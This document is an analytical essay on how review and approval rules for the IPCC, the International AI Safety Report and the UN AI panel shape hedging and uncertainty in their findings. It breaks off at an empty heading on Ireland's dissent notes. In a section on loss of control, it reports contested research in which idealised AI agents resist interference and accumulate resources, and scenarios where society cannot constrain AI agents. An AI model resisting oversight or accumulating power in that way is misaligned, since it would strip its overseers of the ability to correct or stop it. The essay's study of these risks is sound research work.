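# How drafting and review rules shape stated uncertainty in international AI science reports

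## Who writes these reports and what counts as a hedge

In international scientific assessments of AI, experts summarise for governments what research shows about the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Two bodies write the best-known ones. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which came out as an interim report in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), consists of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. It issued a preliminary report that July and announced its first thematic brief, on a single security incident, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

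Much of the science in these reports is unsettled. Before governments read a report, dozens of people comment on the draft, and some of them can change its wording. The rules of drafting and review, as well as the evidence, may therefore affect whether readers learn how uncertain a claim is.

### Why governments wanted them

In November 2023, the UK hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models pose risks partly because their capabilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that until that week the world did not even have a shared understanding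 of the risks.

In *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK then announced that it had commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a report that would summarise existing research and recommend no policies. Sunak credited the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio also cites the IPCC as the model and says the report clarifies where scientists are uncertain or disagree. However, the organisers left out the IPCC's most distinctive procedure, in which governments approve the text.

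The UN General Assembly, which includes all UN member states, created the UN Panel by consensus in August 2025 to write an annual report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum on AI policy (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *FAQ*). Its preliminary report describes the panel's task as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

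Both bodies also speak of an "evidence dilemma". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second edition of the International AI Safety Report that governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Besides the findings themselves, a minister facing this choice needs to know whether evidence of some harm is thin because researchers looked and found little, or because hardly anyone has looked.

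### Who does what

The Chair leads the International AI Safety Report and appoints its writing group, the experts who draft it. The group for the 2026 edition had more than 30 people, with two lead writers at the top and chapter leads below them. The Chair also appoints senior advisers, established researchers who guide the writers and comment on drafts. The 2026 edition had 24 senior advisers.

The Expert Advisory Panel is a separate group, nominated by governments and international organisations, that comments on drafts and advises the Chair. Not all its members are officials. The UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* includes a computer science professor from São Paulo as well as Canada's Chief Science Advisor. According to the list, members also commit to promoting the findings in their own countries, which presumably gives them some interest in wording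 their governments can accept. Bengio and colleagues state that in 2026 the panel gave "technical feedback only".

The 2026 edition lists outside reviewers from 18 companies and about 30 civil society groups. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. One of the civil society groups, SaferAI, also employs a chapter lead, so not all the reviewers are strictly outsiders. The writers take up comments "where appropriate", so reviewers cannot insist on a change.

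The last group is the secretariat, the staff who run the process. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), they collate the Expert Advisory Panel's comments, coordinate the edits that follow, and advise the Chair on making the text suitable for a policy audience. This work can affect hedges, because simplifying a sentence for busy readers can remove an "if". UN staff run the UN Panel's secretariat, which, by the panel's account, does not direct the scientific work.

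Some people serve both bodies. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the 2026 report and sit on the UN Panel. Because of this overlap, the same wording of a claim by both bodies is not evidence of two independent judgements.

### Who has the last word

Under the UK government's 2024 rules, the Chair of the International AI Safety Report makes the final decision on its content, including the wording, if the Expert Advisory Panel cannot agree. The Chair can then keep or remove a phrase like "nobody knows" even if thirty panel nominees object. How the report states uncertainty can therefore depend heavily on the judgement of one person, Yoshua Bengio, who has publicly argued for acting on AI risk soon.

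The UN Panel presents its preliminary report as the "broad consensus" of its expert members, who are not expected to endorse every point, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. Forty people can reach agreement on a contested matter by writing down what they disagree about, by choosing words vague enough for everyone to accept, or by dropping the subject. A consensus rule alone does not favour the honest option of writing down the disagreement.

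Experts write the climate panel's long chapters, but government delegates must agree on every line of the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials read. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, count 195 governments in this process. Approving the report gives governments ownership of it. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, quotes a former chair of the climate panel telling a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the report and so had "full ownership of its contents". The drawback, according to Velasco and colleagues, is that governments may influence what the summary emphasises or softens.

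Mixed rules are possible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have let an advisory council amend the annual report by a two-thirds vote and attach footnotes of dissent. The UN Panel has no such step.

The arrangements that best keep politics out may not be the best at handling uncertainty, because a delegate who dislikes a finding can oppose it by trying to add hedges as well as by trying to cut them. O'Reilly (2022), in *Uncertainty*, describes climate delegates asking for more hedges.

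### Five kinds of hedge

A hedge is wording that states how uncertain a claim is, under what conditions it holds, or who disputes it. Five kinds matter for these reports. The examples are invented, and all concern how many scam e-mails AI systems will write.

1. Probability words: "AI systems will probably write most scam e-mails by 2030."
2. Conditions: "If the cost of running AI models keeps falling, AI systems will write most scam e-mails by 2030."
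3. Ranges or scenarios: "By 2030, AI systems will write between 30 and 80 per cent of scam e-mails."
4. Reports of disagreement: "Some fraud researchers expect AI systems to write most scam e-mails by 2030, while others think criminals will stick with cheap templates."
5. Admitted gaps in evidence: "Only two countries count AI-written scam e-mails, so the global share is unknown."

Probability words, conditions, reports of disagreement and admitted gaps express different kinds of uncertainty. A conditional claim gives no probability that the condition will be met. One can be sure of what follows if costs keep falling and have no idea whether they will. A single probability word can't replace a report of disagreement. If half the experts put the chance at 10 per cent and the other half at 90, an editor who averages them gets "about as likely as not", a view that none of them holds. An admitted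 gap describes the state of research and leaves open the size of the problem. Bengio and colleagues admit one when they write that criminal misuse of AI-generated content is well documented but that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited".

Readers differ over what probability words such as "likely" mean, so the climate panel uses calibrated language, which defines its terms on fixed scales. O'Reilly describes two of these scales. One grades confidence from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. The other ties terms from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain" to ranges of probability. Neither scale covers what O'Reilly calls judgement uncertainty, the possibility that a different group of experts reading the same studies would have reached a different verdict. The panel generally does not assess it. None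 of the five kinds of hedge captures it well either, though a report of disagreement comes closest.

### Hedging, softening and firming

Writers soften a claim when they state it more weakly than the evidence supports, and firm it when they state it more strongly, for instance by dropping a condition. They hedge when they state a claim as strongly as the evidence supports and tell the reader where the evidence stops supporting it.

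Suppose that five trials compared an AI chatbot with human campaigners. In all five, the chatbot changed volunteers' opinions about as much as the campaigners did. No trial followed the volunteers for longer than a week. An author could write any of these:

- Hedged: "In five trials, a chatbot changed opinions about as much as human campaigners did; whether the effect lasts beyond a week is unknown."
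- Softened: "Chatbots may, in some circumstances, have some influence on opinions."
- Firmed: "Chatbots change people's opinions as effectively as human campaigners do."

The softened version contains the most cautious words ("may", "some", "some") and is the least informative. It omits the comparison with humans, which was the finding, and the one-week limit, which was the real uncertainty. So counting words like "may" and "could" is a poor way to check whether uncertainty survived review, since a heavily softened report would score very well. The firmed version is dangerous partly because it reads better than the other two.

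A reader cannot tell the three apart without going back to the five trials. Deletions need the same check, because cutting "probably" is firming if the evidence is still mixed but accurate if new studies have settled the matter.

Softened wording does not prove that anyone applied pressure, either. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists have under-predicted at least some key features of global warming, and suggest that this is partly due to scientific norms such as restraint and moderation. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". If they are right, a text can be too weak before any government or company has seen it.

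### How to tell whether a hedge survived

Comparing drafts is the most direct test. A reader with an early draft, the final text and the comments in between can see which hedge disappeared, at what stage and at whose request. Few readers have these documents. Scientific American's *Spot the Differences in New IPCC Report* relied on leaked drafts to show what had changed in the climate panel's 2013 summary, and most drafts and review comments for the AI reports remain unpublished. Even where drafts exist, crude measurements such as length reveal little, because added text could be hedges, examples or padding. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* recounts that the climate scientist Katharine Mach and colleagues found final climate summaries ran 17 to 53 per cent longer than their drafts.

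Comparing the texts from before and after delegates meet also misses pressure that authors anticipate. *Changing climate change*, a study based partly on interviews, traces how the carbon budget (the total carbon dioxide that the world can emit for a given amount of warming) entered the climate reports. The chapter's authors had heard from review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the idea, so they prepared their sentences for objections before the delegates met.

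Successive editions are easier to obtain because they are public. Fløttum and Dahl (2014), in *IPCC communicative practices*, compared the language of the 2007 and 2013 climate summaries, including how they express certainty and uncertainty, and Carbon Brief's *IPCC* comparison sets statements from successive summaries side by side. These comparisons show that wording changed, but not why. Often the best explanation is that the evidence changed. Bengio and colleagues report that more evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks emerged during 2025, so readers should expect a firmer sentence on cyberattacks in 2026 even if nobody interfered. A change of scope can also mislead, since a hedge about copyright disappears when a report drops the topic. A sentence that grows firmer or weaker while the studies behind it stay the same is more suspicious, though a new author with different habits may be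 responsible.

A dissent note, meaning a footnote or appendix that records a participant's disagreement, proves that someone objected and that the rules let them say so. If a report has no such note, it may mean that everyone agreed, that the objectors gave up, or that they never had the right to one. The 2024 rules of the International AI Safety Report, for example, offer a note only to members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which excludes writers and companies. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain of a "smoothed broad consensus" and ask for a published account of how the UN Panel handles minority positions. Without that account, outsiders cannot tell whether a lack of recorded dissent means that the members agreed.

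The remaining method is to ask participants, who alone can speak to motives. In *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, a former lead author of a climate report's health chapter describes how writers may avoid clear statements in response to critical comments. But participants remember selectively, and many have a stake in the result. Thomas Stocker, who co-chaired the group behind the 2013 climate summary, told the press that the essence of the draft had not changed; Scientific American printed the texts and let readers judge. On its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the UK government likewise says that neither industry nor governments influenced the content. That government commissioned the report and hosted its secretariat, and its claim is hard to check without the drafts.

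Participants can also point to causes other than pressure. At the launch of the UN Panel's preliminary report, one speaker said that members who had never worked together wrote it in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations transcript. If a hedge is missing from the report, the authors may have run out of time.

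## Climate reports: governments approve the summary line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) offers the best evidence on how government review affects wording, because it publishes its drafts and several researchers have compared them with the final texts. Three working groups write its main reports: one on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on ways to cut emissions (mitigation). Each report can exceed a thousand pages and comes with a Summary for Policymakers. A synthesis report, with its own summary, then combines the three. A full round takes up to seven years.

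### From expert draft to approved summary

Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, the work goes in this order:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the elected scientists who run each working group choose the authors.
2. The authors write a first draft. They must identify competing views that have significant scientific support, together with the arguments for them.
3. Outside experts comment on the draft, normally for eight weeks.
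4. The authors revise, and governments and experts comment on the second draft for at least another eight weeks. They also see a first draft of the summary.
5. The authors finish the chapters, and governments send a last round of written comments on the summary alone.
6. Delegates and authors meet for several days. The delegates approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters as a whole.

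Accepting the chapters is much weaker than approving them. Delegates endorse them only as comprehensive, objective and balanced, and the cover must state that governments have not approved the contents in detail.

Governments' control of the summary is limited because every line must be consistent with the chapters. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review that the UN and the IPCC commissioned from an association of science academies, confirms that lead authors and working group co-chairs reject changes they consider inconsistent with their report. The consistency requirement protects the summary against false additions but seems to protect it much less against deletions, because omitting a true finding does not contradict the chapters. Authors may also edit the chapters after the meeting to match the approved summary, if they list the changes in writing.

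According to the InterAcademy Council, approval meetings commonly end with an all-night session, so the people with the most endurance and the countries with the largest delegations can gain influence. Some authors sit next to delegates from their own government, which may also be their employer.

### Published comments as a safeguard

Once a report is final, the IPCC posts the drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies on its website. For the 2007 impacts report, experts sent 22,205 comments on the first draft, and experts and governments together sent 14,873 on the second.

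The InterAcademy Council used this archive to trace the best-known error in that report, a passage giving a "very high" likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if current warming continued. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none objected. On the second draft, one reviewer pointed out that, according to the next sentence, the glaciers would only shrink by the same year. The writers noted, "Missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer cited measurements suggesting that some glaciers in the region were growing. The writers replied that they had been unable to get the references, and the passage stayed in the chapter.

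Commenting on the draft summary, the Indian government called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked the writers to support it with a reference or delete it. The writers replied that they had removed the boxes concerned and shortened the statements. India had an obvious interest in the subject, but any careful reviewer should have made the same request. It apparently had more success than the experts did.

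Publishing the comments helps outsiders find out what went wrong, but only after the report is final. Review editors are supposed to catch problems earlier by checking that authors deal with each comment, but the InterAcademy Council found that they did not always demand a reason when authors rejected one. The published comments also don't cover what delegates say in the approval meeting. For that, outsiders depend on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes as the only media outlet with access. The comment archive may also be incomplete. In a forum post adding to the article *Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Robertson (2026) reports that it is missing comments by a vice-chair of the mitigation group, which the authors had accepted. This is one researcher's claim about one reviewer,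 but studies of the process rely on this archive.

### Calibrated language before and after 2010

In the 2007 reports, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The InterAcademy Council found that many statements given this label in the summary on impacts were too vague for the number to mean anything. One example, rated "very high confidence", begins "Nearly all European regions are anticipated to be negatively affected by some future impacts". It is hard to see what observation could refute this. The council warned that authors who use the scale this way will tend to word their conclusions so that nobody can prove them wrong.

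Other statements were more specific but had little evidence behind them. The summary included a warning, labelled "high confidence", that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50 per cent by 2020. This warning was based on a small number of unpublished studies. The label made it sound more certain, while the words "up to" made it nearly impossible to refute. The council found that the working groups had applied the IPCC's own guidance inconsistently, and it did not blame governments for any of these problems.

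Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, responded to parts of this criticism. They kept the five levels of confidence but told authors to base them on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement (low, medium or high), and not to read them as probabilities. If evidence and agreement are both poor, authors report those two judgements and assign no confidence level. For outcomes whose probability they can estimate, they use a separate scale:

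| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95 per cent probability is both "very likely" and "likely", which covers everything from 66 per cent upwards. If delegates persuaded the authors to replace "very likely" with "likely", the sentence would remain true and consistent with the chapters but would be weaker than the evidence warrants. The authors' best defence is another instruction in the note, to choose the wording that conveys the most information.

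Several other instructions deal with problems that no scale can solve. Authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know. If a finding depends on a condition, they should judge the certainty of the condition and the consequence separately. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that authors write down their individual judgements before the discussion starts. Where the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact.

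### Comparing drafts with approved summaries

The most detailed comparison is by Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. For the eight summaries of the 2007 and 2013–14 rounds, they compared the draft that governments received for written comment with the final text. For the 2014 summary on impacts, they also assigned each of the 886 changes up to two purposes from a list of eleven, such as clarity, scientific rigour or policy relevance.

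The authors made 598 of these changes before the meeting, after reading the governments' written comments, and 288 during it. A study of the meeting alone would therefore have missed two thirds of the revisions. Before the meeting, the authors mostly worked on clarity and rigour, while changes made in the meeting were most often meant to improve policy relevance or add examples.

The category closest to hedging, "degree of qualification", accounted for 5 per cent of the purposes before the meeting and 6 per cent during it, so governments and authors apparently spent most of their effort on other things. These figures call for caution because the category does not distinguish adding a hedge from removing one, and a single changed word can matter more than fifty new examples. The researchers who classified the changes also had inside knowledge of the text, since one of the four, Chris Field,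 had co-chaired the group that produced it.

Sentence-by-sentence comparison may also misrepresent how delegates reach agreement. De Pryck (2021), in *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, used ethnographic methods to study how the summary of the 2014 synthesis report was produced. About 450 people attended the Copenhagen session that approved it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2014). De Pryck concludes that participants reached consensus on the document as a whole rather than on its individual statements, as authors and governments each tried to see their own perspective reflected somewhere. If so, a government may accept an unwelcome sentence because of a welcome one elsewhere. Counting revisions would not show whether a hedge that looks unjustified on its own might have been accepted in exchange for a finding in another part of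 the summary.

Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, checked how the 2022 mitigation report's authors responded to all 4,954 written government comments on its draft summary. On average, 31 per cent of comments led to some change that addressed the point, and 8 per cent led to a deletion. Comments were more likely to succeed when authors responsible for the passage worked in the commenting country. When about a third of those authors were academics from that country, the estimated chance of success was 20 percentage points higher than when none were. Crippa and Bayer attribute this to career incentives, such as research funding and appointments, rather than direct pressure, because authors employed by governments showed no clear favouritism.

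The researchers counted any responsive change as a success, including a correction that made a caption more accurate, so these figures are not evidence that the text got worse. One of the comments the researchers print as examples, from India, asked the authors to delete the word "potential", and the authors did. The authors did not act on another Indian comment, which asked them to add that deploying certain technologies would cost correspondingly more, or on a Saudi complaint that a sentence on projected warming was "policy prescriptive".

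The researchers also ran an experiment in which 167 IPCC authors judged invented government comments on invented draft statements. The commenting government's nationality made no clear difference, though the sample was too small to be conclusive. All six comments asked for weaker or more qualified wording, such as "medium-to-high confidence" in place of "high confidence", and the authors agreed to a change about half the time. They seem to have been fairly willing to add a hedge when a government asked, at least when working alone and without the chapters to check against.

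### The figures that disappeared in 2014

The draft summary of the 2014 mitigation report contained figures showing greenhouse gas emissions for countries grouped by region or income. Delegates could not agree on these figures. Mach and colleagues found that the summary lost three whole figures and ten panels, and that its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233.

Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, write that governments successfully insisted that the IPCC not group them by past emissions and wealth. Nobody seriously disputed the emissions data, but with the Paris Agreement a year and a half away, governments probably feared a precedent for the climate negotiations, where a country's group could determine how much it had to cut emissions or pay.

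Some of the report's authors drew opposite lessons in the journal *Science* that July, a debate that Pidcock (2014) covered in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*. One view was that governments had suppressed accurate information because it was inconvenient, and that the summary should be insulated from politics. Navroz Dubash and two co-authors disagreed and, according to Mach and colleagues, wanted scientists and governments to keep producing the summary together.

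Dubash's side has a reasonable case, because the way a figure groups countries affects what readers notice. If a figure shows current emissions by income group, the growth of middle-income countries stands out. If it adds up emissions since the industrial revolution, the rich countries stand out. Both figures can be accurate, so delegates who objected to one of them were not necessarily objecting to the science. But this is an argument for printing both figures, or for stating that the choice of grouping is contested. Removing the figures left readers of the summary without the data or any account of the disagreement.

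### Erring towards caution, and what approval buys

Brysse and colleagues attribute "erring on the side of least drama" to scientists' own habits. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* extends the criticism to the IPCC as an institution, arguing that assessments on this scale are "inevitably conservative" because participants avoid public disagreement, tend to exclude high-end estimates and risk less damage to their reputations by guessing too low than too high. Lobbying by governments adds to this conservatism. EcoWatch, drawing on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the latest synthesis report, concludes that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, succeeded in weakening the report's message.

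Some claims in the climate reports were too dramatic, though, including those about Himalayan glaciers and African harvests. The InterAcademy Council also cites a Dutch government agency's finding that the 2007 impacts summary emphasized the negative effects of climate change more than the chapters did, and governments had agreed to that emphasis. The council adds that experts who settle on probabilities through informal discussion tend to give too little weight to extreme outcomes in both directions, a problem the "least drama" argument does not cover. As a result, a report can understate the worst case and also present its central estimate with too much confidence.

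Defenders of line-by-line approval mostly accept that it has drawbacks, but argue that it binds governments to the findings. The IPCC's factsheet *How does the IPCC approve reports?* (2013) presents government endorsement as a basis of the report's authority, and adds that the discussion makes statements more direct and less ambiguous. Field, who ran one of these sessions and is therefore hardly neutral, told Inside Climate News that the process is "a little jewel" and the only place where scientists can test their explanations on governments.

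It is unclear whether approval binds governments. Mach and colleagues studied wording, not what governments did afterwards, so their results cannot settle this. Bayer and Crippa provide indirect evidence that it does. They found that governments comment most on passages that touch their national interests, such as oil production, land use or beef, which would be unlikely if approved wording had no consequences. But the same finding also suggests a drawback, because the more an approved sentence binds a government, the more reason the government has to weaken it first.

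In a recent dispute outside the IPCC, neither side gave way. e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*, which relays newspaper accounts, reports that the United States, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia opposed the conclusions of a major UN environment report. The scientists refused to change their findings, and the report came out without an agreed summary that would have committed governments to the scientists' wording.

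### The current assessment cycle

Governments have been arguing about how long review should take in the current, seventh cycle. In February 2025 they agreed on the outlines of the three working group reports but not on a timeline (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*, 2025). At the end of that year they again failed to agree on one and postponed the question to 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Many countries want all three reports finished in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief lists China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among those that want a longer schedule because, they argue, developing countries need more time to review and approve the texts.

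This argument has merit, given the advantage large delegations have in approval meetings. But governments would have the most use for the reports at the 2028 review, and a longer schedule would delay some of them past it. Whatever the motives, a dispute over the schedule can affect which findings negotiators have, even if the text doesn't change.

The United States government has stayed away from IPCC meetings. In an interview carried by SpaceDaily, an IPCC representative said that nearly 50 American authors were attending a drafting meeting with money from philanthropies. Asked whether Washington might still block a report at the approval stage, the representative said that approval sessions have always been difficult because scientists and governments must agree "down to the last word and comma". The question was reasonable because the United States had skipped earlier meetings on the UN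 environment report and then opposed its conclusions. No working group has yet brought a summary to approval in this cycle, so the United States' effect on the wording is still unknown.

### Which wording governments changed

Contested findings about the climate itself usually stayed in the summary through approval, and the text on them got longer. Mach and colleagues found that the text on observed warming in the 2013 summary on physical science grew from 132 words to 217. The text on the apparent slowdown in warming, which the press had seized on before the meeting, grew from 54 to 128. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions in the text on the carbon budget, and delegates reportedly approved that part of the summary last, as *Changing climate change* recounts. One complaint was that a figure left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. The finding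 stayed anyway, and the text on it grew from 145 words to 275.

Governments sometimes fought over a single word. *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* retells a story about the 1995 summary from the climate scientist Michael Mann, who is not a neutral source. In his account, delegates from major oil-exporting countries spent two days contesting the statement that humans had an "appreciable" influence on the climate. The final text uses "discernible", which means that scientists can detect the influence but does not imply that it is large. Whether this change understated the finding or made it more accurate depends on whether the evidence already supported "appreciable".

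Governments deleted most where the text sorted countries into groups or touched on their obligations to one another. They cut the emission figures, the pages on cooperation and, from the 2014 synthesis summary, a whole box on the climate treaty's central aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. But a box on the same subject in the 2014 impacts summary survived long discussions and grew by a third, so the topic alone did not decide the outcome. Mach and colleagues attribute such differences partly to how the scientists chaired the session and to the mood in the room. In the two summaries with the tensest meetings, on impacts in 2007 and on mitigation in 2014, participants cut 47 and 33 words for every 100 they added, compared with 7 to 17 in the other six.

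Governments seem to have made comparatively few changes to the IPCC's confidence and likelihood terms during approval, although the evidence comes largely from one summary, approved in a fairly cooperative session. An official reading an approved summary can therefore trust these terms more than the choice of subjects, but would have to read the underlying chapters to find out what was left out.

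## The interim report of May 2024: a chair with the last word

One scientist, the Chair, decides the wording of the International AI Safety Report, so government delegates cannot strike a finding from it as they can from a climate summary. The UK government set this rule on 1 February 2024 in a 33-clause document of "principles and procedures". The Chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writing group then had until the Seoul AI summit that May to finish a first version, which the UK government published as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). This interim report was the first test of whether hedges survive review better when governments' nominees can comment but not vote.

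### What the rules do to a hedge

Clause 8 has the greatest effect on hedging. Under it, reports should state clearly where experts agree and acknowledge "where and why" the wider expert community disagrees. A minister can do little with the knowledge that experts disagree unless the report also explains why. If they disagree because some expect strict regulation and others expect none, the minister knows to watch how regulation develops. Because the clause covers the whole field, writers should report a dispute even if they all take the same side.

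Under clause 10, reports should acknowledge the limits of the evidence they cite "where relevant", but the writers decide which limits are relevant.

Clause 11 rules out policy recommendations. Writers who don't have to justify a proposal have less reason to make the evidence for it sound stronger. But the rule can also lead them to leave out a condition that a finding depends on, if that condition is a policy. In the interim report, the writers acknowledge that the pace of AI progress depends partly on regulation but don't discuss how regulation might change it. Clause 11 did not strictly require this omission, since describing a policy's effects is different from recommending it.

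Clause 32 lets the Chair settle disputes within the Expert Advisory Panel. Clause 17 goes further, giving the Chair final authority over the scope of the report, the choice of writers and the content, "including wording in the final version", whether or not the panel agrees. On a literal reading, the Chair could overrule a unanimous panel, so panel members could not force the Chair to remove a hedge or to keep one.

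The secretariat collates the comments (clause 28), and whoever condenses the comments of 32 people influences which objections look serious. Suppose six members object to the phrase "some experts believe" because they want to know how many experts. If the secretariat summarises this as "several members found the wording vague", the writers may cut the phrase instead of giving a number. The rules don't require anyone to publish the comments, so outsiders might never find out.

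Clause 33 lets panel members see a near-final version before they decide whether to ask for a dissent note. A note doesn't change the disputed sentence, but the option to request one may indirectly protect hedges, since a member who can record an objection has less reason to push for vaguer wording.

### What came from the IPCC and what did not

The IPCC's practices inspired the principles, according to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. For instance, both the IPCC and the AI report have to present competing views. Governments nominate experts to both, but the IPCC can choose its authors from among the nominees, while the AI report's nominees only advise.

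The interim report's rules lack the IPCC's line-by-line approval, its scales for confidence and likelihood, its review editors and its public archive of comments and replies. Adopting the last three would not have given governments any power over the text. The archive would have let readers check whether anyone had persuaded the writers to drop a hedge.

The UK's publicity left some doubt about how much say governments had. In the February announcement, Bengio said the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". In the foreword to the interim report, he stressed that the UK had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. Both statements are true if "a hand" means comments, but a government that heard only the first might have expected more. According to a disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor,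 or any government that supported it. It is therefore hard to know who vouches for a phrase like "broad consensus".

### Disagreement over loss of control

The writers use "loss of control" to mean future scenarios in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight), even once it is clear that they are causing harm. Experts broadly agreed that the AI systems known in May 2024 posed "no significant loss of control risk", because their capabilities were too limited. The writers report that, for future systems, some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

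They also explain that the dispute is hard to settle because researchers have no agreed method for estimating how likely loss of control is, or when AI systems might have the relevant capabilities. The interim report is also careful with the evidence that worried researchers rely on. In mathematical models, many idealised agents resist interference and accumulate resources because doing so helps them achieve their goals. But most of these models assume a randomly chosen goal, while real developers have considerable influence over their systems' goals. The writers conclude that such behaviour in more realistic conditions is supported only "weakly as of this writing". They mention that several hundred AI researchers signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, but they also note that it did not explicitly refer to loss of control, which someone trying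 to raise the alarm would probably have left out.

However, the section barely indicates how many experts hold each view. "Some" and "others" could mean half the field or a handful of people. The writers did better on jobs, where they state that economists consider scenarios of a dramatic fall in the demand for labour "relatively fringe". Officials would have learned a great deal from a similar remark about whether concern over loss of control is fringe or widely held. The writers may have had no good basis for one, but they could have said so.

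The executive summary condenses the section and changes these hedges. The "no significant" risk becomes a broad consensus that current AI "lacks the capabilities to pose this risk", which is slightly firmer. The summary omits the three positions and states only that experts disagree about how plausible loss of control is, when it might happen and how hard it would be to mitigate. But it states more directly than the section that disagreements about such risks often come from different expectations about which precautions society will take, how well they will work, and how fast AI will advance in the meantime. Someone who read only the summary would therefore learn why experts disagree, as clause 8 requires, but not how far apart they are.

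### Disagreement over present abilities

Experts also disagreed about what AI could already do. The interim report first lists what most of them accepted in May 2024. AI systems could write short computer programs, hold a fluent conversation and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science. They could not do useful household tasks as robots, reliably avoid false statements or develop entirely new complex ideas. Experts disputed whether the systems could be said to reason, but generally agreed that they fell short of human-level reasoning.

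Part of this dispute is about the word "capability", which has no widely accepted definition in AI research because researchers can observe only what a system does in particular situations and have to infer what it can do in general. They may underestimate a model that turns out to do more when someone finds a better way to prompt it after its release, or overestimate one that does well on a test but fails outside it.

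The writers illustrate the problem with a mathematics test on which the model GPT-4 at first scored 42.5 per cent. Later work with the same model raised this to 84.3 per cent, close to the score of human experts. But developers had accidentally trained some models on the answers to such tests, and models could fail in ways that people would not. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" might be unable to answer the question "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?"

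The interim report pairs each of six skills with a limitation, for instance broad knowledge with inconsistency, and creativity with made-up facts. This layout puts a hedge next to every claim, which makes it hard to quote the skill and miss the weakness. It may also make the two look equally important when they are not.

On biological weapons, the interim report distinguishes weak findings from missing research. The few available studies gave no clear evidence that current AI systems helped people obtain dangerous pathogens more easily than the internet did, while future large-scale threats had "scarcely been assessed". In the reference list, an asterisk marks publications by AI companies and preprints with at least half their authors from such companies. Bengio still wanted the next edition to be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling a study was given its methods.

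The writers arguably understated one disagreement. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that reviewed the report for its own readers, noticed an attempt to "straddle" the view that current methods will keep yielding better AI and the view that they are a dead end without new breakthroughs. The writers call these views "not necessarily incompatible", because AI systems reason worse than most people but improve with each generation. A sceptic could accept both facts and still think the methods are a dead end.

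The law firm also says the dispute over future progress is between members of the Expert Advisory Panel, whereas the interim report attributes it to "experts". The mistake is understandable, because the contributors say they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" but never list them, so readers cannot tell whether "some experts" are outsiders or contributors.

### Ireland's two dissent notes

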